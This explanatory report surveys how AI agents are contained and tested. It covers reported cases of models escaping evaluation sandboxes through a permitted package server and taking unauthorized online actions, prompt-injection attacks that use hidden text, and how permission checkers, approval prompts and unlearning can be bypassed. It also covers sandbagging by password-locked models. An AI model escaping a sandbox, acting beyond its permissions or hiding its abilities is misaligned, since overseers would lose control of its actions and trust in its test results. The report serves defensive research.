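Such a record might have exposed the problem months earlier. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar referred to an earlier request for evidence other than transcripts and objected that the earliest incident then disclosed had gone undetected for about three months. The January incident, which Anthropic found in August, had gone undetected for about seven.

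If an agent misuses a permitted package server to reach the internet, the firewall around the sandbox records only ordinary traffic to that server, so the operator also has to record what the package server sends out.

### Stopping the run

An alarm prevents harm only if someone responds by stopping the run. On 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed its incident, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

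OpenAI has since tightened its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may still be too slow, since 15 systems installed Mythos 5's package in an hour or less. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity automatically. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It will sometimes be wrong, but having to repeat a test is usually far less serious than a break-in at another company.

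An agent with an impossible task also needs a way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to do so failed. It tried seven more times before the session ended. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to end the task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution. This gives agents less reason to look for a way out of the sandbox, but it does not make the sandbox stronger.

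### What else the laboratories changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models until the testers adopted the new practices. It also moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

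OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls so that breaking into one program or service does not by itself give an agent access to the internet. This addresses the weakness of permitted services, because an agent that took one over would still have to defeat a second barrier. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company also requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools. As the Mythos 5 incident showed, this monitoring works best alongside records that do not depend on the reasoning.

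Some tests need internet access. In August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For tests like this, Anthropic says it will work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. Some ordinary work also needs outside access. The hospital's coding agent can manage with a closed network and a set of approved packages, but an agent that answers patients' emails has to send messages. A firewall that lets those messages through cannot distinguish a correct reply from one that reveals another patient's diagnosis, so the hospital also needs to check each message before it goes out.

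## Permission checks outside the model

The hospital's email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search the hospital's files and send replies. This combination exposes it to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. A supplier's email might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward a confidential contract to another address. A person would not see this text, but the model receives it in the same stream as the hospital's own instructions.

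Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker may control, and it can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. An assistant without private data has nothing to leak. If it reads only the hospital's own text, an outsider cannot plant an instruction. If it cannot send anything out, the data stays inside, although a planted instruction could still make it delete files.

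The third condition is easy to underestimate because an agent can send data without an email program. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions hidden in letters one pixel high. The instructions could make Google's Gemini model collect login details and code from the user's files and send them out by opening a malicious website in a browser.

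An assistant that answers suppliers needs all three abilities. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's input separately, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates an order from a quotation of one. Training a model to ignore planted text, or filtering the text first, lowers the risk without removing it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, recount how attackers who knew the defence defeated most of twelve such methods more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the twelve were originally reported to let almost no attacks through. Attackers can also try many times, since a hundred emails cost almost nothing to send. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's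 figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. Attacks on it succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent with a hundred.

### A checker with a short list of actions

The hospital can instead assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and use a reference monitor to stop the resulting action. A reference monitor is a program outside the model that must approve every sensitive action before it runs. The idea dates from a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which required that the monitor check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

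*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, by Manish Bhattarai and Minh Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies this idea to AI agents. The operator first writes a finite list of action types, such as reading a document or sending an email, and specifies the parameters each type takes. Every action then goes through three steps.

1. The model proposes an action from the list and fills in its parameters, such as the recipient and the text of an email.
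2. A checker, σ, works out a decision from the action, its parameters and the context, which includes the user's identity and the labels on the data involved.
3. If the decision is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real command to the email system. If it is "deny", nothing runs.

In symbols,

**σ(action, parameters, context) ∈ {allow, deny}**

The checker contains no language model and always returns the same result for the same input, so persuasive wording in an email has no effect on it. The model also never writes raw commands to the email system. It can only request actions from a list, so if the list has no action for emptying the mailbox, the model cannot request it.

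To judge an email, σ has to know where its text came from. The design therefore gives each piece of data a label, and the labels have an order:

**untrusted ⊑ internal ⊑ confidential**

Data may move up this order but not down, so the assistant may copy a public web page into a confidential file but not a confidential file into a message to the public. Text that draws on several sources gets the highest label among them.

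The design also separates reading from acting. A planner reads the untrusted emails and can propose actions, but it has no access to privileged tools. A worker carries out the approved actions and sees only labelled summaries of the emails or fields extracted from them. If text planted in an email takes over the planner, the attacker can only propose actions.

### A planted instruction and a genuine request

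Readers need only two of the paper's example policies to follow an attack on the hospital. The first forbids emailing confidential text unless a separate, logged step has declassified it. The second forbids the agent from opening anything confidential without the user's confirmation when the agent's most recent input was untrusted.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to summarize the day's emails from suppliers, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the contract for a new scanner.

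| Proposed action | Labels available to the checker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's email | Email: untrusted | Allow |
| Open the scanner contract, as the hidden text demands | Contract: confidential; latest input: untrusted | Deny, because the manager has not confirmed it |
| Send the manager a summary of the supplier's email | Summary: untrusted | Allow |
| Send the contract to the attacker, in a session where the assistant had already opened it | Text of the message: confidential | Deny, because nobody has declassified the contract |
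| Send the contract to the hospital's outside lawyer, at the manager's request | Text of the message: confidential | Deny, for the same reason |

The last row describes ordinary work. The lawyer needs the contract and the manager is entitled to send it, but the first policy depends only on the text's label, which is the same in both cases, so the manager has to declassify the contract first. That step protects the hospital only if a person must approve it. Declassification is one of the actions the model can propose, so a policy that allowed it without approval would also let the attack through.

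The second policy has a gap, because it considers only the latest input. If the assistant read the supplier's email and then an internal price list, the latest input would be internal, and the checker would let the hijacked model open the contract. The first policy would still stop the contract from leaving by email.

This gap arises because the order uses one scale for two properties. "Untrusted" describes who may have written the data, and "confidential" describes who may read it. A patient's email is both, since an outsider wrote it and few people may see it. On a single scale, text that mixes untrusted and confidential data is labeled only confidential, so the warning about its origin is lost.

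Microsoft's system FIDES keeps the two properties apart. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for trust and another that lists its permitted readers. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Text drawn from two documents is open only to people who may read both. If the contract is open to the manager, the finance office and the lawyer, and the budget to the manager, the finance office and the auditor, then a message based on both has these readers:

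**{manager, finance, lawyer} ∩ {manager, finance, auditor} = {manager, finance}**

The secrecy policy allows an email to be sent if all its recipients are permitted to read its contents. The contract can now go to the lawyer without being declassified, but not to the attacker. The policy blocks an email to the lawyer only if the hospital left the lawyer off the list of permitted readers.

FIDES also lets an assistant handle an email without exposing its main model to the text. It stores the text in a variable, and the main model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to other tools. If the task depends on whether the email asks for a meeting, a second model without tools can read the text and answer yes or no. Planted text could make that answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction to forward a contract.

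The labels track data but don't cover what people can infer from an agent's behaviour. If the assistant schedules a call with the supplier only when the contract contains a certain clause, the supplier learns something about the contract even though no text has leaked. Costa and colleagues excluded these indirect flows from their guarantee because preventing them would block almost every outward action after the agent had read a secret.

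### What the two theorems prove

Bhattarai and Vu support their design with two theorems. The first is about systems that put trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream and tell them apart only by content. According to the theorem, an attacker can forge any learned separation, meaning that some text must exist that has a non-zero probability of making the model treat untrusted material as a trusted instruction.

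The paper only sketches a proof, and the central step assumes the conclusion. It describes a separation based on content as a heuristic over text that the attacker controls, then declares such heuristics "forgeable by construction", which is the claim it needs to prove. A model that treats all text as data, and so obeys nobody, is a simple counterexample because it cannot be fooled into obeying an attacker. Such a model is useless, but it shows that the theorem needs a further assumption, that the model follows some instructions.

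A narrower claim has a short proof. Let *f* be the rule that decides whether the model obeys, with the whole stream of text as its only input. If an attacker can produce exactly the stream that would result from the hospital giving the instruction, *f* has the same input in both cases and must give the same result. A model that obeys the hospital therefore also obeys the attacker.

Whether an attacker can do this depends on the system. Someone who writes one email controls only part of the stream, and the software that assembles the stream can delete any imitation of the marker that opens the user's turn. The attacker then needs text that works even outside the user's turn. Researchers can find such text for a given model by experiment, but the theorem does not show that it always exists.

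The phrase "non-zero probability" weakens the result further. Language models usually choose each word at random from a distribution that gives every word some chance, so almost any output has a non-zero probability even without an attack. A success rate of one in a trillion would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem supports only the conclusion that training alone cannot guarantee a rate of zero. The evidence that planted text is a practical danger comes from experiments like those on the twelve defences.

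Under the second theorem, denied or unlisted actions never run if σ is correctly implemented. This follows almost immediately from the paper's definition of a correct implementation, which includes complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through σ and only allowed actions run.

The theorem is sound, and it is useful mainly for identifying which premises an auditor should check. Those premises may fail because the agent has a second route to the same action, like the package service through which OpenAI's models reached the internet, or because the adapter does something other than what σ approved. For example, if an attacker has changed the lawyer's entry in the address book, an approved message to "the lawyer" goes to the attacker.

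The theorem also doesn't establish that σ has the right rules or facts. If a clerk wrongly files the contract as internal, σ will follow its rules and allow the assistant to send it out. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim to unauthorized actions, so it doesn't cover harm from permitted ones. They propose targets for a future test, such as blocking fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate actions, but report no results.

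### Tests of Progent and FIDES

Researchers have tested related systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks place instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules permit only a search for that email. The list also requires reading recent messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model then proposes wider permissions. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might propose a permission for that too.

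An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Any wider policy needs approval, so planted text cannot quietly extend the agent's permissions even if it fools the model that writes the rules. But the solver cannot distinguish a necessary permission from a malicious one. In the example, both would widen the policy and come from the text of an email.

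With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained as useful as before. In that test, the system imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both ran the agent and wrote its rules. They used eight tasks from each of three areas and ran the whole study three times. They also designed an adaptive attack that presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

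| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one hand-written template, and did not optimize the text by computer or limit the attack to tools that the rules already allowed. They say the result is consistent with a deterministic check being harder to beat than a filter, but does not prove it. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this approach.

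The office tasks contribute nothing to the comparison, because the model ignored the planted text there even without a defence. The three averages are about 39, 6 and 4 per cent when those tasks are excluded.

Progent cut the number of completed tasks by two-fifths in this test and used about 15 times as many model calls per task. The losses were in Slack and office work, while the banking score did not change. Shi and colleagues found little loss with a stronger model, so poorly written rules may explain much of the difference.

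The checks in FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that broke FIDES's policies. Costa and colleagues also measured how many tasks their agents completed when there was no attack, again with GPT-4o.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
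| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Better models should recover some of this loss. GPT-4o often confused the variables that hide untrusted text, and FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks with the stronger model o1, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. A better model can't recover the rest, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow payment instructions in an untrusted file, and the policy is designed to block such payments.

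The perfect security score is also partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out which fields an outsider could write to.

Researchers can also test a checker without first fooling a model. *Parallax* sends harmful actions straight to the checker, as if an attacker already controlled the model completely, so its results measure the checker alone. The system blocked 98.9 per cent of 280 attacks in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest. In the Progent test, by contrast, the zeros for office work came from the model's tendency to ignore the planted text, and they lowered the average for the defence.

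### Proofs that a checker fails safely

If a checker crashes or loses its connection and the agent carries on without it, the fault has the same effect as permission. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a checker that fails closed, meaning no action runs unless the checker has returned a valid approval. The checker runs as a separate process because an agent might be able to replace a check inside its own program. The agent also will not start if it cannot reach the checker.

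Dobrin and Chmiel used computers to prove the fail-closed property at two levels. They used an SMT solver to show that, in a mathematical model of the system with the fail-closed settings on, any action that gets through has explicit permission and involves no connection error. They also used a tool called Kani to verify a function in the actual program for every possible input.

That function is very small. It belongs to a circuit breaker, which temporarily stops sending requests when the checker keeps failing. Its inputs are the breaker's state (one of three values), whether the waiting period is over, and whether a trial request is already under way. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases, few enough for a person to check by hand. The proof's advantage is that it applies to the code in use and developers can rerun it after every change.

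The proof does not cover most of what the hospital would want to know. The function determines whether a request may proceed to the checker, not whether the assistant may forward a contract. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that evaluates policies, signs permissions and keeps the log, but did not prove it correct. They have not yet confirmed that the circuit breaker registers the checker's true state under heavy load. Their threat model excludes an operator who signs a malicious policy, and their checker tries to prevent the actions that result from prompt injection, not the injection itself.

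They also ran the checker against a program built to rewrite its own safety-critical parts. The checker refused all 704 attempts and permitted 296 harmless changes. The company had designed the attacks itself and had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the checker.

Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the checker stop the agent. The hospital could tolerate a day without automatic replies to suppliers, but for an agent that passes urgent test results to doctors, a wrongly refused message might do more harm than a leak.

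### Who writes the policy

A checker enforces a mistaken policy as reliably as a good one. The hospital's security staff can write fixed rules, such as a ban on sending patient records to any address outside an approved list. The staff know the hospital's legal duties but cannot foresee every task. A language model can write rules for each task, but then the trusted base includes the model's judgement. Progent allows both kinds of rule and applies the fixed ones first, so the rules for a single task cannot permit what a fixed rule forbids.

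Someone also has to assign the labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that if a developer forgets one, the deployed form of FIDES treats the data as trusted, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. They add that the user's request normally counts as trusted, so if a manager pastes a stranger's text into a request, that text gets the manager's authority.

Policies can also miss harmful combinations. Tallam (2026) observes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary permission systems judge each request separately, whereas an agent can cause harm through a series of permitted steps. A rule that allows payments of up to €1,000 also allows twenty payments of €1,000, unless the checker keeps a running total. The checker therefore has to keep a record of the session, and the hospital has to decide which totals and sequences matter.

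### When people approve every request

Most of these designs refer difficult cases to a person, who may soon stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that they approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that people were careless.

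An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. According to the website Hyrax, the people in the test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic has made this automated review the default for most of its subscribers. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through, so it makes the forbidden event less likely but not impossible.

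A deterministic checker can reduce the number of approval requests, because a person needs to review only the actions that its policy does not clearly allow. In Progent's tests, only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that researchers should judge such systems by how often they need a person. They consider comparisons with an unprotected agent unfair, because that agent would need approval for every consequential action to be safe.

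Their own agent plans its work to need fewer approvals. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the whole email once instead of approving ten actions. This agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. But each approval covers more, so a user who vouches for an email with a hidden eleventh task authorizes that task too.

The content of the questions a user must answer may matter as much as their number. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply labels to the commands an agent types into a computer's shell. The effects of these commands are hard to predict from their text, so Flowsh runs each one in a sandbox and holds back its file changes until it has compared them with the policy. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave, since nobody can take back data that a server has received. The user then has to judge an effect, such as confidential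 data going to an unknown server, instead of a line of code.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On office-style work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower. In a separate test with nobody available to approve actions, none of the 19 attacks succeeded.

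Fewer and clearer questions should help, but the number of questions does not show how well people answer them. Anthropic's testers refused 17 per cent of dangerous requests early in a session, and even at that rate people would approve about five of every six. If the hospital lets its manager approve the release of any contract, the manager becomes part of the trusted base, and the guarantee is only that no contract leaves without the manager's click. For events that must never happen, such as sending the whole patient database to an outside address, the policy can block the action without offering anyone an approval button. To allow it, an administrator would have to edit the policy itself, outside the conversation that an attacker can influence.

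## Removing dangerous abilities from the model itself

Sandboxes and permission checks do nothing once someone runs a model's weights elsewhere, either because they stole the weights or because the developer published them. A guarantee that covers this case has to be built into the weights.

Most of the research concerns biology, where a model that can explain a patient's infection may also be able to explain how to make a virus more contagious. The model must not supply knowledge that someone needs to make a biological weapon. The threat model includes people who have the model's weights, along with the time and rented processors to train it further. Developers can leave dangerous text out of the training data, train the dangerous knowledge out of a finished model, or arrange the training so that this knowledge ends up in parts of the model they can delete.

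### Leaving dangerous text out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats and removed any training document that contained several of them, about 8.4 per cent of the main collection. In a less strict version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

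O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this exam, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version that did not show the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

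The team then attacked its own models with fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

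The ten-thousand-step attack still took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rent of $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the text would be harder to get than the computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and real weapons material would require rarer expertise. They do not know how much text an attacker would need. A filter of this kind probably hinders an amateur far more than a state laboratory, which already employs people who could write the missing documents.

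Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to describe a laboratory technique but not to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

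In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data, since a harmless article may contain one dangerous sentence. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although even the largest model was small by current standards.

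One of their filtered models explained that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". That model would be no use to the patient with the hospital letter, and a real filter for dangerous biology would have to leave medical knowledge intact. Dangerous knowledge may be harder to separate from useful knowledge in computer security, because defenders and attackers study the same flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with whether a model can work out something dangerous from individually harmless documents.

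### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that material when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 biology questions and asked models each one twice, once without help and once with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them do badly even with the abstract, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

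An agent with a search tool could find the abstract by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool, so the model would add little. This is a fair reply for questions that one paragraph can answer, but it is less convincing for a strong model that can combine forty papers into a plan, which a search engine does not do.

They also suggest that this weakness could be useful, because a company could train its model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate library and connect the library only for vetted researchers. The guarantee would then depend partly on a permission check outside the model.

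### Training a finished model to forget

Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run. Unlearning starts from a finished model and is much cheaper. A widely used method called RMU feeds the model dangerous text and pushes its internal state towards a meaningless random direction, while holding the state steady on other text. It minimizes

**L = E_dangerous ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_other ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²**

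Here *h*(*t*) is the model's internal state at token *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is the state before unlearning, *u* is the random direction, *c* sets how far to push, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else. E is an average over each kind of text.

The model then answers dangerous questions badly, but most of the knowledge seems to stay in the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites earlier work in which retraining recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly removed knowledge. When Rathi and Radford attacked their largest models, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as much text as undoing the token filter.

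The survey offers a geometrical explanation for one common method. Training leaves the weights at the bottom of a very narrow valley, so a small push in almost any direction takes them out of it. Newer methods look for a wider valley by training against the worst small change δ that an attacker could make to the weights θ:

**min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)**

This helps against changes no larger than ρ. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can keep training past that limit.

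### Knowledge in parts that can be deleted

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added four small modules to a model before training it, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared part of the model only half the time. Deleting a module afterwards removed much of the model's knowledge of that subject. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. A developer could keep the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else.

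The method worked almost as well as filtering when all the text was accurately labelled, and better than filtering when half the labels were missing. With half missing, filtering left the model as good on the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 60 per cent for the modules. Roland and colleagues think that a module that has begun to specialize also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on its subject. An earlier method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also handled wrong labels well, but required some extra computation.

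Sixty per cent is still far from ignorance. These models had 800 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues suggest that most of what a small model learns from any text is ordinary language. The gap widened as models grew to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues have not tested the method on the largest commercial models, and their attack fine-tuned the models on only about half a million tokens.

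Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to separate the knowledge after training, in three existing models of up to 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The method has four steps:

1. Find the experts that biology text uses more than general text does. An expert chosen for 12 per cent of biology tokens and 3 per cent of general ones scores 9 points, while one chosen for 20 per cent of both scores zero. Copy the eight highest scorers in each layer as new experts, and weaken the originals.
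2. Continue training, letting biology text change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to the right group.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Clean up what remains with a light round of RMU.

The results for Qwen3.5, the model on which the paper's headline figures are based, show how much each step contributes.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio score (guessing gives 25%) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
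|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| RMU alone, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3% | 82.0% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8 per cent score, which applies when a developer finishes all the fine-tuning before deleting the experts. Someone who downloads the public model would have to fine-tune it without the deleted experts, so the closest test of that threat is the 63.0 per cent in the fourth row. That is almost exactly the score before RMU, which suggests that fine-tuning reversed RMU and only the effect of the deletion lasted. The second of the three models showed the same pattern, while the third kept more of the effect of RMU. The fine-tuning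 data also consisted of ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed, which an attacker would include.

The deletion also removed some harmless knowledge. On the biology and health questions in the general test, the second model scored 68.2 per cent after deletion and RMU, compared with 85.8 per cent after RMU alone.

### From failed tests to a claim of inability

Whichever method a developer uses, someone has to show that the ability is gone, or that the model never had it. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out how to do this for cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of safety argument, and inability is the one that rests on the model's weakness.

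The writer first divides the danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI helps someone without technical training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, which might include a hospital's network. The writer then keeps only the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones.

Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so the next step replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises. Experts, or trials with human participants, have to show that anyone able to carry out the attack could also complete the tasks. Finally, the testers run the model on these tasks, explain why their tests were thorough enough, and compare the scores with a threshold, which the institute did not specify.

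Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to this way of arguing by drawing on older safety engineering. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because test aircraft failed to crash. They also criticize the template for attaching evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. Filtering the training data partly answers the first objection, because it gives a reason, based on how the model was built, to expect the failures that testers observe.

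### How the tests can mislead

Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they do not try hard enough. Suppose a model completes a certain attack once in 200 attempts. Ten attempts will all fail with probability 0.995¹⁰, or 95 per cent, and the testers may report that the model cannot do it. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Better instructions, more computation or a little fine-tuning could also let an attacker succeed where testers failed. Testers therefore have to try at least as hard as the attackers in the threat model, and they seldom know how hard that is.

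The task may be a poor proxy for the dangerous ability. Anthropic has used an exercise that asks a model to design fragments of viral DNA that evade DNA manufacturers' screening. The automatic grading can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject some that might, so the company plans to drop it.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Seamless Deception* (2026) describes models trained to hide what they know about a topic unless the question includes a password, a random string of letters. Larger models were better at hiding their knowledge. A tester without the password would see a model that seemed ignorant of the topic. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to conceal knowledge, not that it would decide to do so itself, but the test scores would look the same in both cases.

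Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a milder example. To measure the model's full ability in biology, the company tested a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, and it found no sandbagging when it monitored the finished model.

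Even a correct test result can go out of date. Testers examine a model with certain tools and a certain amount of training, but someone may later connect it to a search engine, a library of papers or a program for designing proteins. O'Brien's open-book test shows how much one page of text can change the result.

### Inspecting a network and inferring an absence

A hospital can inspect its firewall and try a forbidden connection, and the result applies to any model behind that firewall, unless the model is clever enough to find a flaw in it. But no known inspection of a model's weights can show that they lack a piece of knowledge. Testers can only infer its absence from failed attempts to elicit it, and they have to repeat the tests for each new model.

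Deletable modules are an intermediate case. Anyone with the file can confirm that the virology module is gone, but not that the other parts learned no virology. In Jin and colleagues' first model, the remaining parts still scored 62.9 per cent. With filtering, an auditor could search the training data for forbidden documents, but outsiders rarely get the chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that the large developers who mentioned such filtering in 2025 did not say precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

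Resistance to fine-tuning is better evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than a low test score is. If the model still scores low after thousands of steps of training on the subject, the knowledge was probably not hidden in the model, because even a little training tends to bring hidden knowledge out. Developers who keep their weights private can run this test too.

### How developers came to rely on safeguards

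The AI Security Institute observed that developers make an inability argument, usually without spelling it out, whenever they present low test scores as a sign of safety. It warned that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. Scores began to approach it in 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues quote three company documents from that year. Google DeepMind wrote that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level within months. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

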